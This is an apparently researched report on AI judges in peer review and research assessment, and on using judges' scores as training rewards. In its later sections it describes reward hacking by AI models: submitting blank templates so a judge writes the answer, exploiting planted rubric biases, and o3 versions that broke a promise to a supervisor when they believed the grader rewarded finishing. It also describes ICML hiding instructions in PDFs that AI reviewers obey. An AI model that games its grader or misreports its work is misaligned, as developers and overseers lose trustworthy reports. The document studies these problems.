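Thelwall considers indicators from the open database OpenAlex the most transparent option because OpenAlex publishes the source code of its algorithms. Anyone can repeat the citation count, although nobody knows why millions of scientists cited the works they did.

Organisers who use an AI judge can publish the model's name and version, the prompt, the text they gave it and how they combined its scores. With a downloadable model, anyone can also inspect the weights, the numbers that determine its output. But even most small models have at least 7 billion weights, and an author can't understand the reason for a score by reading them. Asking the model for reasons helps less than it seems to, because language models can write plausible explanations for poor decisions. Human reviewers can't fully explain their judgements either, but a panel can question them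 and hold them responsible.

Openness also makes it easier to tailor papers to an AI judge. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to release their prompts, model versions and details of how they use the results, so that independent researchers can look for bias. But in their rewriting experiment, a model rewrote each paper using the AI reviewer's comments on the original. An author who knows a conference's model and prompt can generate such comments as often as they like.

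Organisers could reduce this conflict by giving the prompt and model details to an independent auditor before the deadline and publishing them after the results. Authors could not test their submissions on the exact system, but outsiders could later check what the organisers did. The auditor would have to test for bias beforehand, since nobody else could. The organisers would also need a new prompt for the next round.

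### What would an appeal examine?

A researcher who disputes a citation count can look for missing citations or a misclassified article. UKRI applicants can reply to their reviewers. An appeal against an AI score could examine whether the organisers ran the system as they said, or whether the score was right.

To check how the organisers ran the system, an applicant needs the text, the prompt, the exact model version, the settings and the random seed (a number that fixes the random part of the output). The main chat websites don't let users set a seed, though some companies allow it for software that connects directly to their models. Companies also withdraw old models, so the scoring is easier to check years later if the organisers used a downloaded model and kept it. The check could reveal that the organisers scored the wrong version of a paper or a file with missing tables.

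Rerunning an AI judge can't show whether its original score was right. Suppose an application's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the organisers average five runs. The average then has a typical error of 0.5/√5, or about 0.22. If that average is 0.1 below the cut-off and nothing else is known about the application, five new runs would put it above the cut-off about 38% of the time. This would give every applicant just below the cut-off, but none just above it, a reason to ask for a rerun. An appeal about quality therefore needs a person to read the application.

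Appeals also miss scores that are too high. Thelwall warns that a model may give a high score to an article that every expert would dismiss as wrong or fake. The article's author won't appeal, so organisers would have to check a sample of the top-scoring papers themselves.

### False precision and changing models

An average of 3.24 might be quite different if another model did the scoring, even though it looks like a measurement. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models score 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, using the versions the human reviewers had seen. The last column of the table shows how much higher accepted papers scored than rejected ones.

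| Scores from | Average score | Rank correlation with human average | Accepted minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | – | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 7.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 | 7.9 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

The human scores influenced the decisions, which partly explains the larger gap in the first row. Among the models, only GPT-5 gave useful information about these papers, although Llama 4's scores would have looked just as exact.

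GPT-5's correlation is also far higher than the 0.15 that Baumann and colleagues found for their AI reviewers on 60 papers from the same conference. The two teams used different models and prompts. GPT-5's result is based on 50 papers, so its true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.75. A claim that AI scores agree with experts means little unless it names the model, the prompt and the test.

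Regular testing matters more for AI judges than for the Impact Factor, whose formula rarely changes. Thelwall suggests building a standard set of articles with expert scores on which evaluators could test each new model, but admits that this would be challenging. With n articles, chance typically moves a weak correlation between model and expert scores by about 1/√n, or 0.05 for 400 articles. Having 400 articles in each of the REF's 34 subject areas would require expert scores for 13,600 articles.

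They could reuse the set only if they restricted access to it to keep it out of the models' training data. An old set also would not show the effects of tailoring, because its authors had no reason to write for an AI judge, so some of the test articles would have to be recent submissions.

Thelwall also considered whether scores should stay stable when models change. One model might rate 20 of an author's papers as excellent, and next year's model only five. He decided against making stability a principle because evaluators seldom assess the same work twice, and each REF covers a new set of outputs. That is reasonable for the REF but less convincing for someone who applies for several jobs in a year, unless the committees follow the principle about individuals and don't rely on the scores.

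### How would AI reviews change what researchers do?

Thelwall expects the prompt to show researchers what an assessment rewards, much as guidelines for human reviewers do. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that an AI tool can do this even if it only tells human reviewers which checks a paper has passed. If the checks include preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before they collect data, more authors will preregister. They may then put less effort into theory or exploratory work, which have no checks.

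AI reviewers could also create unnecessary work for authors. In the reviews that Fichtl and colleagues collected, human reviewers recommended an action for 69% of the weaknesses they raised, while the three models did so for 97% to 100%. The models more often suggested extra experiments or analyses, while people more often asked for clarification or changes to the text. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate points, compared with 11 in human reviews. An author who tried to satisfy an AI reviewer could spend months on additions of little value, which would be easier for a large laboratory than a small one. Editors could limit the problem by telling authors which points they must address.

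### Cost and copyright

Cost is the main argument for accepting some of these weaknesses. Thelwall considers the REF's cost of about £7,000 per researcher prohibitive for less important exercises. He argues that insisting on an otherwise ideal method may even be irresponsible when money is short or the decision is minor.

Expert review accounted for only about £360 of the £7,000. At £360 per researcher, a university would pay £180,000 for experts to assess 500 researchers. The AAAI-26 system cost under $1 a paper, so using it to review five papers from each researcher would cost less than $2,500. The difference is still very large, and it matters most to institutions that could not pay for experts at all.

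The Impact Factor spread partly because it was cheap, so a low price alone should not justify adopting an AI judge. Organisers should also account for testing, appeals and the time authors spend tailoring their papers to the judge. They should compare it with other cheap options, such as evaluating less often or using a partial lottery.

Copyright can rule out an AI judge that would otherwise be suitable. Thelwall cites Elsevier terms that forbid combining its material with an AI tool, although the publisher allows some non-commercial text mining of subscription articles by people with legal access. The common open-access licences permit non-commercial processing by a model that doesn't learn from the text, and 64% of articles were open access by 2023. A ministry may therefore be allowed to score some articles when a for-profit consultancy would not be. National laws also differ. Japan and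 Singapore have copyright exceptions for commercial AI, whereas in January 2026 evaluators in China seemed to need the publisher's permission.

### How much authority should an AI judge have?

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews. They say any system that does so must preserve the diversity of expert opinion and be hard for authors to manipulate. Their experiments on the similarity of reviews and on automated rewrites convinced them that current systems fail both conditions. They add that meeting both would not be enough, because organisers would still have to decide who is accountable for mistakes and how much human oversight to give up for speed. They accept AI help with tasks that people can check quickly, such as finding invented references. They are more cautious about tools that look for errors in proofs or statistics, because some have had false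 positive rates as high as 35%.

Evidence from other fields supports their concern about diversity. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 separate criticisms in human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The overlap between two AI reviewers' criticisms was 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. But about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were unlike any the human reviewers made. The diversity condition is therefore a strong argument against replacing a human panel with several AI reviewers, but a weak one against adding a single AI review to the human ones.

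King and Worthington, whose AI reviews did better than those of well-paid experts, are much more willing to change how journals work. One of their options, which Turner (2026) describes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, is for a journal to publish an official prompt. Authors would submit the resulting AI review with their paper and a letter explaining any remaining disagreements with it. The editor would also see an AI review from a secret prompt, call in human reviewers for hard cases and make the decision.

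Under this arrangement, everyone could rehearse with an AI reviewer as part of the procedure. The secret prompt would give some protection against papers that authors had polished only to satisfy the public prompt, though this protection would be weak if both prompts ran on similar models.

Critics doubt that the evidence supports such a large change. The three former editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, but each judged only ten pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, objects that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that a language model generated the comparison criteria, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. An outsider may mistake a thorough but generic review for an expert one. Erz nonetheless believes that language models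 are excellent reviewers and uses them on his own drafts.

Turner thinks AI can take over much of the work of helping authors improve a paper, but wants an accountable person to decide whether the paper is important enough for a particular journal. This division of work is sensible on the present evidence.

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue that the debate about who reviews best overlooks a more basic question, whether reviewers can establish the right answer when they make a decision. They examined ten common criteria and concluded that reviewers can do so fairly reliably only for complete reporting, and partly for five others, including technical correctness and reproducibility. For novelty, significance, clarity and suitability for the venue, they conclude that no reliable answer is available at that point, so better reviewers,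 human or AI, can't remove the uncertainty.

Wang, Spinde and colleagues therefore propose limits on every reviewer's influence. Whoever writes a critique should not also turn it into a recommendation. A second evaluator should check important judgements before they affect the decision, authors should be able to challenge them, and the record should show which influential judgements turned out to be poorly supported. One version has two separate tracks:

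- An AI system writes a critique without a score. People then record where they agree, where they disagree and what is missing before they form their own judgement.
- People write critiques. An AI system gives each one the score that fits it best and checks whether the evidence supports it.

A chair sees the results of both tracks and decides.

They have tried this on only one borderline paper, with ChatGPT-5.1, one experienced chair, and four people who supervised an AI critique. All four supervisors found the work easier than ordinary reviewing, but this may be partly because two of them chose not to consult the paper. If supervisors often skip the paper, they could approve an AI reviewer's mistakes. The chair found the decision neither clearly easier nor clearly harder.

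Rushforth and colleagues compare the risks from AI by what depends on an assessment, rather than by who performs it. They see the most danger for national systems that pay universities for publications, because AI can produce plausible papers in bulk. As an example of the pressure, they cite papers that use data from NHANES, a US health survey. From 2014 to 2021, journals received about four such submissions a year, but in the first ten months of 2024 they received 190. Exercises like the REF face a serious but different risk, because experts can still recognise poor work but might secretly use AI to judge it. Advisory exercises like the Dutch one are less exposed, since less money and reputation depend on the result and people can discuss their use of AI openly.

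No one has compared how much people secretly use AI in the different systems, but the reasoning fits earlier reforms, in which behaviour changed most where money or jobs were at stake. The reasoning also suggests that a funder could combine the proposals by letting an AI judge comment freely on drafts and advisory reports, and requiring the stricter checks that Wang, Spinde and colleagues propose wherever its opinion could lead to someone being denied a grant.

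### The rules in force

Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 63 leading AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals in May 2026.

| Rule on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Allowed for some purposes | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| The venue itself uses AI reviews | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

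Conferences that allow reviewers some use of AI mainly permit help with language. Of the 18 medical journals in the same row, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript, which protects confidentiality but leaves an AI system little material to assess. The two venues that use AI reviews themselves are AAAI and *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*.

According to EIFL, an organisation that works with libraries, the Directory of Open Access Journals recommends that reviewers not write reports with generative AI. The directory also advises journals to disclose the tools they use, validate them and have people check the results. New guidelines in South Korea restrict the use of AI and ban hidden prompts, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

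Research funders began by banning reviewers from using generative AI. The US National Institutes of Health barred them from using it to analyse applications or write critiques in June 2023, and UKRI barred its reviewers and panel members from using it in assessment in September 2024. UKRI's more recent plan to explore AI-assisted assessment doesn't necessarily conflict with that ban, because a test on the funder's own secure system avoids some of the risks created when a reviewer pastes a confidential application into a public chatbot.

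Rushforth and colleagues expect REF organisers would probably respond to secret use of AI with a formal ban, which they could not enforce consistently. If they openly allowed AI instead, they might face legal challenges to decisions that nobody could fully explain. Compliance with a ban would be especially hard to check if the organisers again deleted the scores of individual articles, because outsiders could not look for signs that some assessors had copied a model's scores.

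### How ICML enforced its ban

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had an unusual opportunity to test a ban on language models in peer review in 2026, because it adopted two policies after surveys showed that its community was divided. Policy A prohibited language models at every stage of reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish the final text, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or write the review. Authors could insist on Policy A for their papers only if they were willing to follow it as reviewers.

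In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how ICML's organisers looked for violations of Policy A. The organisers hid instructions in every paper's PDF telling any language model that read it to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being chosen. ICML forbids authors to hide instructions in papers, but the organisers used the same method to help enforce the rules. A person checked every flagged review, and the organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one at 1 in 10,000.

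The ICML organisers found 795 violations by 506 reviewers, all of whom had either chosen Policy A or said they would accept either policy. They deleted the reviews. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who review other papers in connection with their own submissions. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but the rate among reviewers under Policy A must have been higher, since only they could break this rule. The true number of violations was probably also higher. Most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time in tests, so the check may have missed up to about 200 more reviews whose writers pasted the output directly. Reviewers could also avoid detection by rewording the output or removing the instructions, and the method was public for almost the whole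 review period.

ICML caught hundreds of careless violations with very little risk of a false accusation, so Baumann and colleagues go too far when they call such a policy impossible to enforce. Still, ICML's method can't enforce the finer distinctions in Policy B. A hidden phrase may show that a reviewer gave the paper to a model, but not whether the reviewer asked it to explain an equation or to find the paper's weaknesses.

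The penalty may also be unfair. Agarwal and colleagues did not judge the quality of the deleted reviews or the reviewers' intentions, and co-authors who may not have known about the violation also lost their papers. Organisers may need a harsh penalty when they can detect only some violations, but they could direct it at the reviewer, for example by barring that person from submitting the following year.

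### What happens when reviewers hide their use of AI?

Most journals don't look for violations as systematically as ICML did. *Fighting Fire with Fire* uses the term "shadow AI" for tools that reviewers and editors use without any official control, and notes that journals find this use hard to observe or measure. Many reviewers have an obvious reason to save time. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, usually unpaid.

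Disclosure rules may also achieve little if editors have no reliable proof of a violation or won't impose a penalty. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, reports reviewing three papers in two months that he believed AI had largely or substantially written. All three journals required authors to disclose such use, and he considered each disclosure missing or incomplete. He told the editors, who said they would not act. This is one reviewer's experience, and he relied on his own sense of how AI text reads.

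Most of the principles on openness and testing can't work when reviewers hide their use of AI. Nobody can rerun a score if they don't know that a model produced it, and an author can't challenge a prompt that only the reviewer has seen. If two of a paper's reviewers used the same model, an editor may also mistake their agreement for that of two independent experts. Where AI is banned, reviewers who obey the ban spend more time on each review than those who ignore it.

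Some conferences now try to make this use transparent. ICLR (2025) required reviewers at its 2026 conference to disclose any use of language models and take responsibility for the output. For 2027, its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* also requires anyone who uses a model to write or edit a review to submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. Organisers can then compare the two to see whether the model changed the reviewer's opinion. A dishonest reviewer could still have a model write the "original" assessment, or disclose nothing.

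NeurIPS offers reviewers an approved AI tool, so they have less reason to use another in secret. Its 2026 handbook forbids them to share submissions with any language model that NeurIPS hasn't approved. In a separate voluntary experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns reviewers to review a paper with no AI help, open-ended help or more structured help, all on the conference's reviewing site. Baumann and colleagues say that area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, will judge the reviews without knowing which kind of help each reviewer had. The comparison could show whether approved help improves reviews, though volunteers may use AI more carefully than reviewers who would hide their use of it.

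## What changes when the score is used to train an AI system?

Conference rules govern how people use AI judges. AI developers also use judges' scores to train other models, and in that case the response to the score is automatic. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which repeats three steps hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The model produces several outputs for the same request.
2. A judge scores each output. This score is the reward.
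3. Software adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely and outputs like the low-scoring ones less likely.

The judge may be a program that checks answers against a key, a language model with a list of criteria, or a reward model trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer.

A common version of the third step compares each output with the others for the same request:

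Advantage = (the output's reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four outputs receive rewards of 2, 3, 3 and 4, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The software makes the last output more likely and the first less likely. Rewards of 3.0, 3.1, 3.1 and 3.2 would give the same advantages, so a judge's slight preference can affect training as much as a strong one.

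### How training differs from chasing citations

Citations to a paper take a year or more to build up, and even a prolific researcher publishes only a few hundred papers in a career. In the experiments in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), the judge scored 76,800 answers in a single run, which had 300 training steps with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem.

A researcher also needs some idea of what attracts citations, such as a fashionable topic, but training reinforces any feature that goes with higher scores, including features that nobody has noticed.

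Training can only reinforce what the model already produces at least occasionally. In one test, the judge wrongly accepted every answer that lacked a box around the final result. A model that sometimes gave such answers began to exploit the flaw at about training step 150, after the judge had accepted around 300 of them. Another model gave only five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the flaw.

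Professional norms restrain researchers to some extent. In the survey of coerced citation, only a little over half of respondents said they would pad their references for a journal known to demand it. The training procedure has no equivalent restraint. A model may have learned from earlier training to avoid cheating, and developers can penalise tricks they know about, but otherwise training rewards any trick that scores well.

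### Four ways an indicator can fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The table gives two examples of each, one from citations and one from AI.

| Mechanism | Citations | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional: high scores are partly luck | The most cited of 1,000 papers is probably good, but also lucky | The answer that a judge scores highest out of 100 is usually worse than its score suggests |
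| Extremal: a relationship breaks down at extreme values | A paper with 50 citations has probably influenced more people than one with 5, but one with 5,000 may be a standard reference that few authors read | Longer answers are often better, so a model learns to write far longer ones than anyone wants |
| Causal: raising something that goes with quality doesn't raise quality | Strong teams attract foreign partners and citations, but ordering a weak team to find a partner may not improve its research | Strong papers often report record results, so a model learns to claim a record |
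| Adversarial: someone or something manipulates the score | Journals stack citations | A model submits a blank template that leads the judge to write the answer itself |

The regressional mechanism is the mildest. If quality and noise both follow bell curves and are independent, the expected quality of a selected item is:

Expected lead in quality = lead in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

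When quality and noise have equal variance, a paper that scores two stars above average is expected to be one star above average in quality. With this kind of noise, choosing papers with even higher scores still improves quality, though by less than the scores imply.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show mathematically that the effect of pushing a score higher depends on how common very large errors are. A very high score remains a sign of quality if such errors are rare enough, but if they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from errors. Pushing the score higher may then achieve nothing, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a weak Goodhart's law, or do harm, which they call a strong one.

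The extremal mechanism can also do harm, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it especially worrying because there is often little or no warning. A judge can agree with experts on every test paper and still fail on outputs unlike any paper people have written, and training tends to produce such outputs.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model to supply the "true" score instead. They trained smaller judges on its preferences, then optimised models from the GPT-3 family against those judges. As optimisation continued, the smaller judges' scores kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell.

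They tested two kinds of optimisation. The simpler one, best-of-n, leaves the model unchanged. The model writes n answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. The true score of that answer follows this formula:

True score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how much the selected answers differ from the model's ordinary ones. It is the square root of a standard statistical distance, which for best-of-n equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the judge's flaws reduce that improvement.

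The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve. It assumes the judged score rises in proportion to d (as 1.2 × d), which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Judged score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.44 | 0.81 |
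| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

With these constants, the true score peaks at about 147 answers. Someone who saw only the judged score would have no reason to stop there. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the formula is:

True score = d × (α − β × ln d)

If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score is 1.00 when d is 1, 1.31 when d is 2, 1.23 when d is 4 and −0.32 when d is 8. A negative score means the model is worse than before training. Reinforcement learning changes a model much more than best-of-n changes the choice of answers, so the values of d in the two formulas aren't comparable.

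Training against larger judges, or judges trained on more comparisons, produced higher true scores. A penalty for moving far from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated that dividing the training into k rounds, each with a judge retrained on fresh human feedback, adds β × d × ln k to the true score. In the example with d = 4, four rounds would raise the true score from 1.23 to 4.00. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short. The formula still gives a quantitative reason for the Leiden Manifesto's advice to regularly review and update indicators.

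The experiment left out two problems. A model supplied the "true" score, so the results don't cover cases where people's own judgements are wrong. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that the formulas might break down once models could.

### Later work on the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The problem can therefore occur even when there is no separate judge.

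The improvement a developer can get by optimising a model against a judge depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and K, how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point, measured as d². *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to the square root of K or ln M, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may reduce it.

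By this rule, the achievable improvement grows slowly with more data. Increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by about 11%, and doubling the improvement possible with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. Developers therefore can't expect to make a judge safe for unlimited optimisation just by collecting more ratings.

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which flaws a judge has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added known flaws to one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their judge scored answers against a list of criteria, then added a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained a small model in eight settings (four features in each of two tasks) and tracked the score with and without the bonus.

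In six of the eight settings, the score with the bonus kept climbing while the score without it stalled or fell. The model began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478. It began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training then reinforced both together. In the other two settings it never began, possibly because the model rarely produced the feature.

Models that exploited a bias planted in the judge did worse on tests of the task they had trained for than models trained without a planted bias. On a benchmark of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with no planted bias. After training with a judge that rewarded self-praise, it scored 36.1. Its developers would have seen the reward rise while the model got worse at answering health questions. Some of the affected models lost little on more general benchmarks.

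### Citations as a training signal

Some developers now use scientific judgement as the reward. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. They trained a judge to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best judge was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% before training, and did about as well on papers published after the training period.

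Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. For each starting paper, the model wrote several ideas, the judge compared every pair, and an idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models compared ideas from before and after training, and chose the trained model's idea for 81.5% of starting papers.

Most of the advantage behind that figure didn't depend on citation data. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not learned from citations, the trained model still won 73.0% of comparisons. Also, the evaluators were language models, and nobody carried out any of the ideas, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

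It is also unclear what the judge learned. Training on citations improved its predictions of both peer-review scores and the online attention a paper received. Tong and colleagues see this as evidence of general scientific judgement, but learning to recognise popular work would produce the same pattern.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, used a similar method in computer science. They trained a judge to sort ideas into five levels, based on the citations per year of the papers the ideas came from. It chose the right level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5, which was not trained for the task. They then used the judge to train an idea generator, and a panel of three OpenAI models compared the generator's ideas with those in real papers. The share of generated ideas that the panel rated as impactful rose from 30.7% to 51.7%.

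The trained model's share varied widely between panel members. It was 81.8% when judged by GPT-4.1 and 19.9% when judged by GPT-5.1. All three panel members' scores showed an improvement, but the percentages don't measure how many of the ideas were good.

One sample from the trained generator describes a system for detecting fake faces and states that it achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", but nobody had built or tested the system. Kale and colleagues present the sample as a success because it is concrete and technically detailed. Automated rewrites of ICLR papers also added claims without evidence, and a reward based on citations does not penalize such claims.

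These training methods avoid a familiar fault of citation counts, which is that they favor popular specialties. Kale and colleagues didn't adjust citations for differences between specialties, so their judge may overrate popular ones. But the training only compares ideas for the same research goal. If the judge adds half a point to every idea about a popular goal, the group's average also rises by half a point, and each idea's advantage over that average stays the same. The bias still matters if the generator can apply a popular method to an unpopular goal.

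### Accepted papers and AI reviews as training signals

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) gave a model the question behind each of a set of papers accepted by a conference, and rewarded it if an AI judge decided that its idea matched the paper's abstract. During one run, the model began to submit blank templates with phrases such as "your answer here". The judge could see the abstract, so it filled in the missing idea, compared its own text with the abstract and awarded full marks.

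The average reward stayed near zero for the first six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. Salimi and colleagues discovered the trick behind this apparent breakthrough by reading outputs that had earned full marks, and then changed the judge.

Their final judge consists of several AI agents that debate each idea. In a test on 177 ideas that experts had labelled, none of the ideas it rewarded was undeserving, compared with 15% of those the original judge rewarded. But the test ideas came from earlier training runs, so the test can't show whether the judge would resist tricks that a model hasn't yet discovered.

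Rewards can also come from a list of criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract research goals and grading criteria from published papers. They then trained a model to write research plans, with a copy of the original model as the judge. After about 120 steps, the judge's scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger model. The plans had gained unnecessary detail. The researchers kept the version of the model from step 100.

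This version gives the best evidence that such training can produce something experts value. Twenty-five machine learning experts compared the model's plans for 100 research goals from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and thought it more likely to lead to good results. But it won only 36.4% of comparisons on feasibility and 43.7% on how clear it was to carry out.

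The weakness in feasibility matches a gap in the reward. Goel and colleagues report that their judge was poor at assessing cost and effort. Salimi and colleagues' judge did not assess experimental details at all, and their trained model also got worse on feasibility. Similarly, a researcher may neglect teaching if they know that a committee counts only papers.

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different loophole. If a research question and its grading criteria come from the same part of a paper, the question may give away the answer, and a model can earn the reward by paraphrasing the question. *PaperGym* takes the question from a paper's goal and background, and the criteria from its methods and experiments. Its questions gave away 3.7% of the criteria, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing collections.

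*IdeaReward* (2026) offers both a benchmark for judges of research ideas and a trained judge, which suggests that this line of work is becoming established. Some automated research systems also revise their own papers in response to AI reviews. Salimi and colleagues describe one, CycleResearcher, which includes a loop of review and revision in its research process. If the same reviewer guides the revisions and scores the final paper, a higher score is weak evidence of better research, just as a high exam mark is weak evidence of learning if the student practised on the same exam. A separate judge or human experts would have to confirm the improvement.

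### Models that aim at the grader

In these examples, training rewarded particular habits, such as superfluous detail or blank templates. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, such a model behaves just like one that tries to do what they intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and taught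 the other the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 programming tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more often than earlier ones. The versions differed little when the documents described a conflict between the preferences of two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later versions were not simply more responsive to the documents in general.

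Højmark and colleagues also applied their method to versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The behaviour of these versions shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The method resembles the one behind the best evidence on self-citation in Italy, where professors' behaviour varied with how much they stood to gain from accreditation. In both cases, researchers inferred a motive from how behaviour changed with the incentive. Højmark and colleagues could test for a motive more directly because they controlled what each model believed and could compare otherwise identical copies.

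The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. They come from a single training run and mostly from programming. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one side. The upward trend is still good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue its grader's approval.

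None of this work tested a model trained to do or propose research. If such a model acquired the same tendency, it might recommend a fashionable project to a user who needed a careful replication, because it predicted that a judge would score the fashionable project higher. An improvement in the judge's scores would not show whether this was happening.

### Do papers and reviews feed back into later judges?

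AI judges learn from the scientific record, and AI systems now write part of that record. A judge's preferences could therefore influence papers and reviews, which could then influence the next judge. In their survey of AI-written papers and AI reviewers, Wang and colleagues explain that reuse of such material does not by itself demonstrate this feedback loop. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to trace particular papers or reviews into a later system and show that they changed its behaviour. They found much less direct evidence for this than for AI's effects on writing and reviewing.

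Tong and colleagues tested their AI judge partly by reusing review scores from ICLR conferences between 2017 and 2026. Detection software classified about a fifth of the 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated, so AI may have produced some of the scores the judge was tested against. Tong and colleagues don't say how many of their pairs came from 2026, and they used these scores for testing, not training.

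Citation data could carry distortions in the same way. Kale and colleagues collected their counts in March 2026, when paper mills and AI-assisted writing had already affected citation records. Suspected paper-mill articles in cancer journals attracted extra citations, so a judge trained on such data might learn to reward the style of those articles. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it has happened, and paper mills may be less of a problem in computer science than in cancer research.

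The loop amplifies bias more when a larger share of each new judge's training scores comes from the previous judge. Suppose that this share is f, the other scores are unbiased, and each new judge adds a bias b of its own. After many generations, the total bias approaches b ÷ (1 − f). If f is 0.21, the estimated share of AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026, the loop increases the bias by only 27%. If f is 0.8, the bias becomes five times as large. Human scores in the training data limit the effect, as long as the people who gave them haven't adopted the AI judge's preferences.

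Researchers could test for a loop by training two judges on the same papers and comparing both with new scores from experts. One judge would train on all available reviews, and the other would train only on those that software doesn't classify as AI-generated. Errors by the software would make the comparison imperfect. Reviews from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are a safer source of human scores, but they don't cover topics that have emerged since.

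## How should AI judges in alignment research be overseen?

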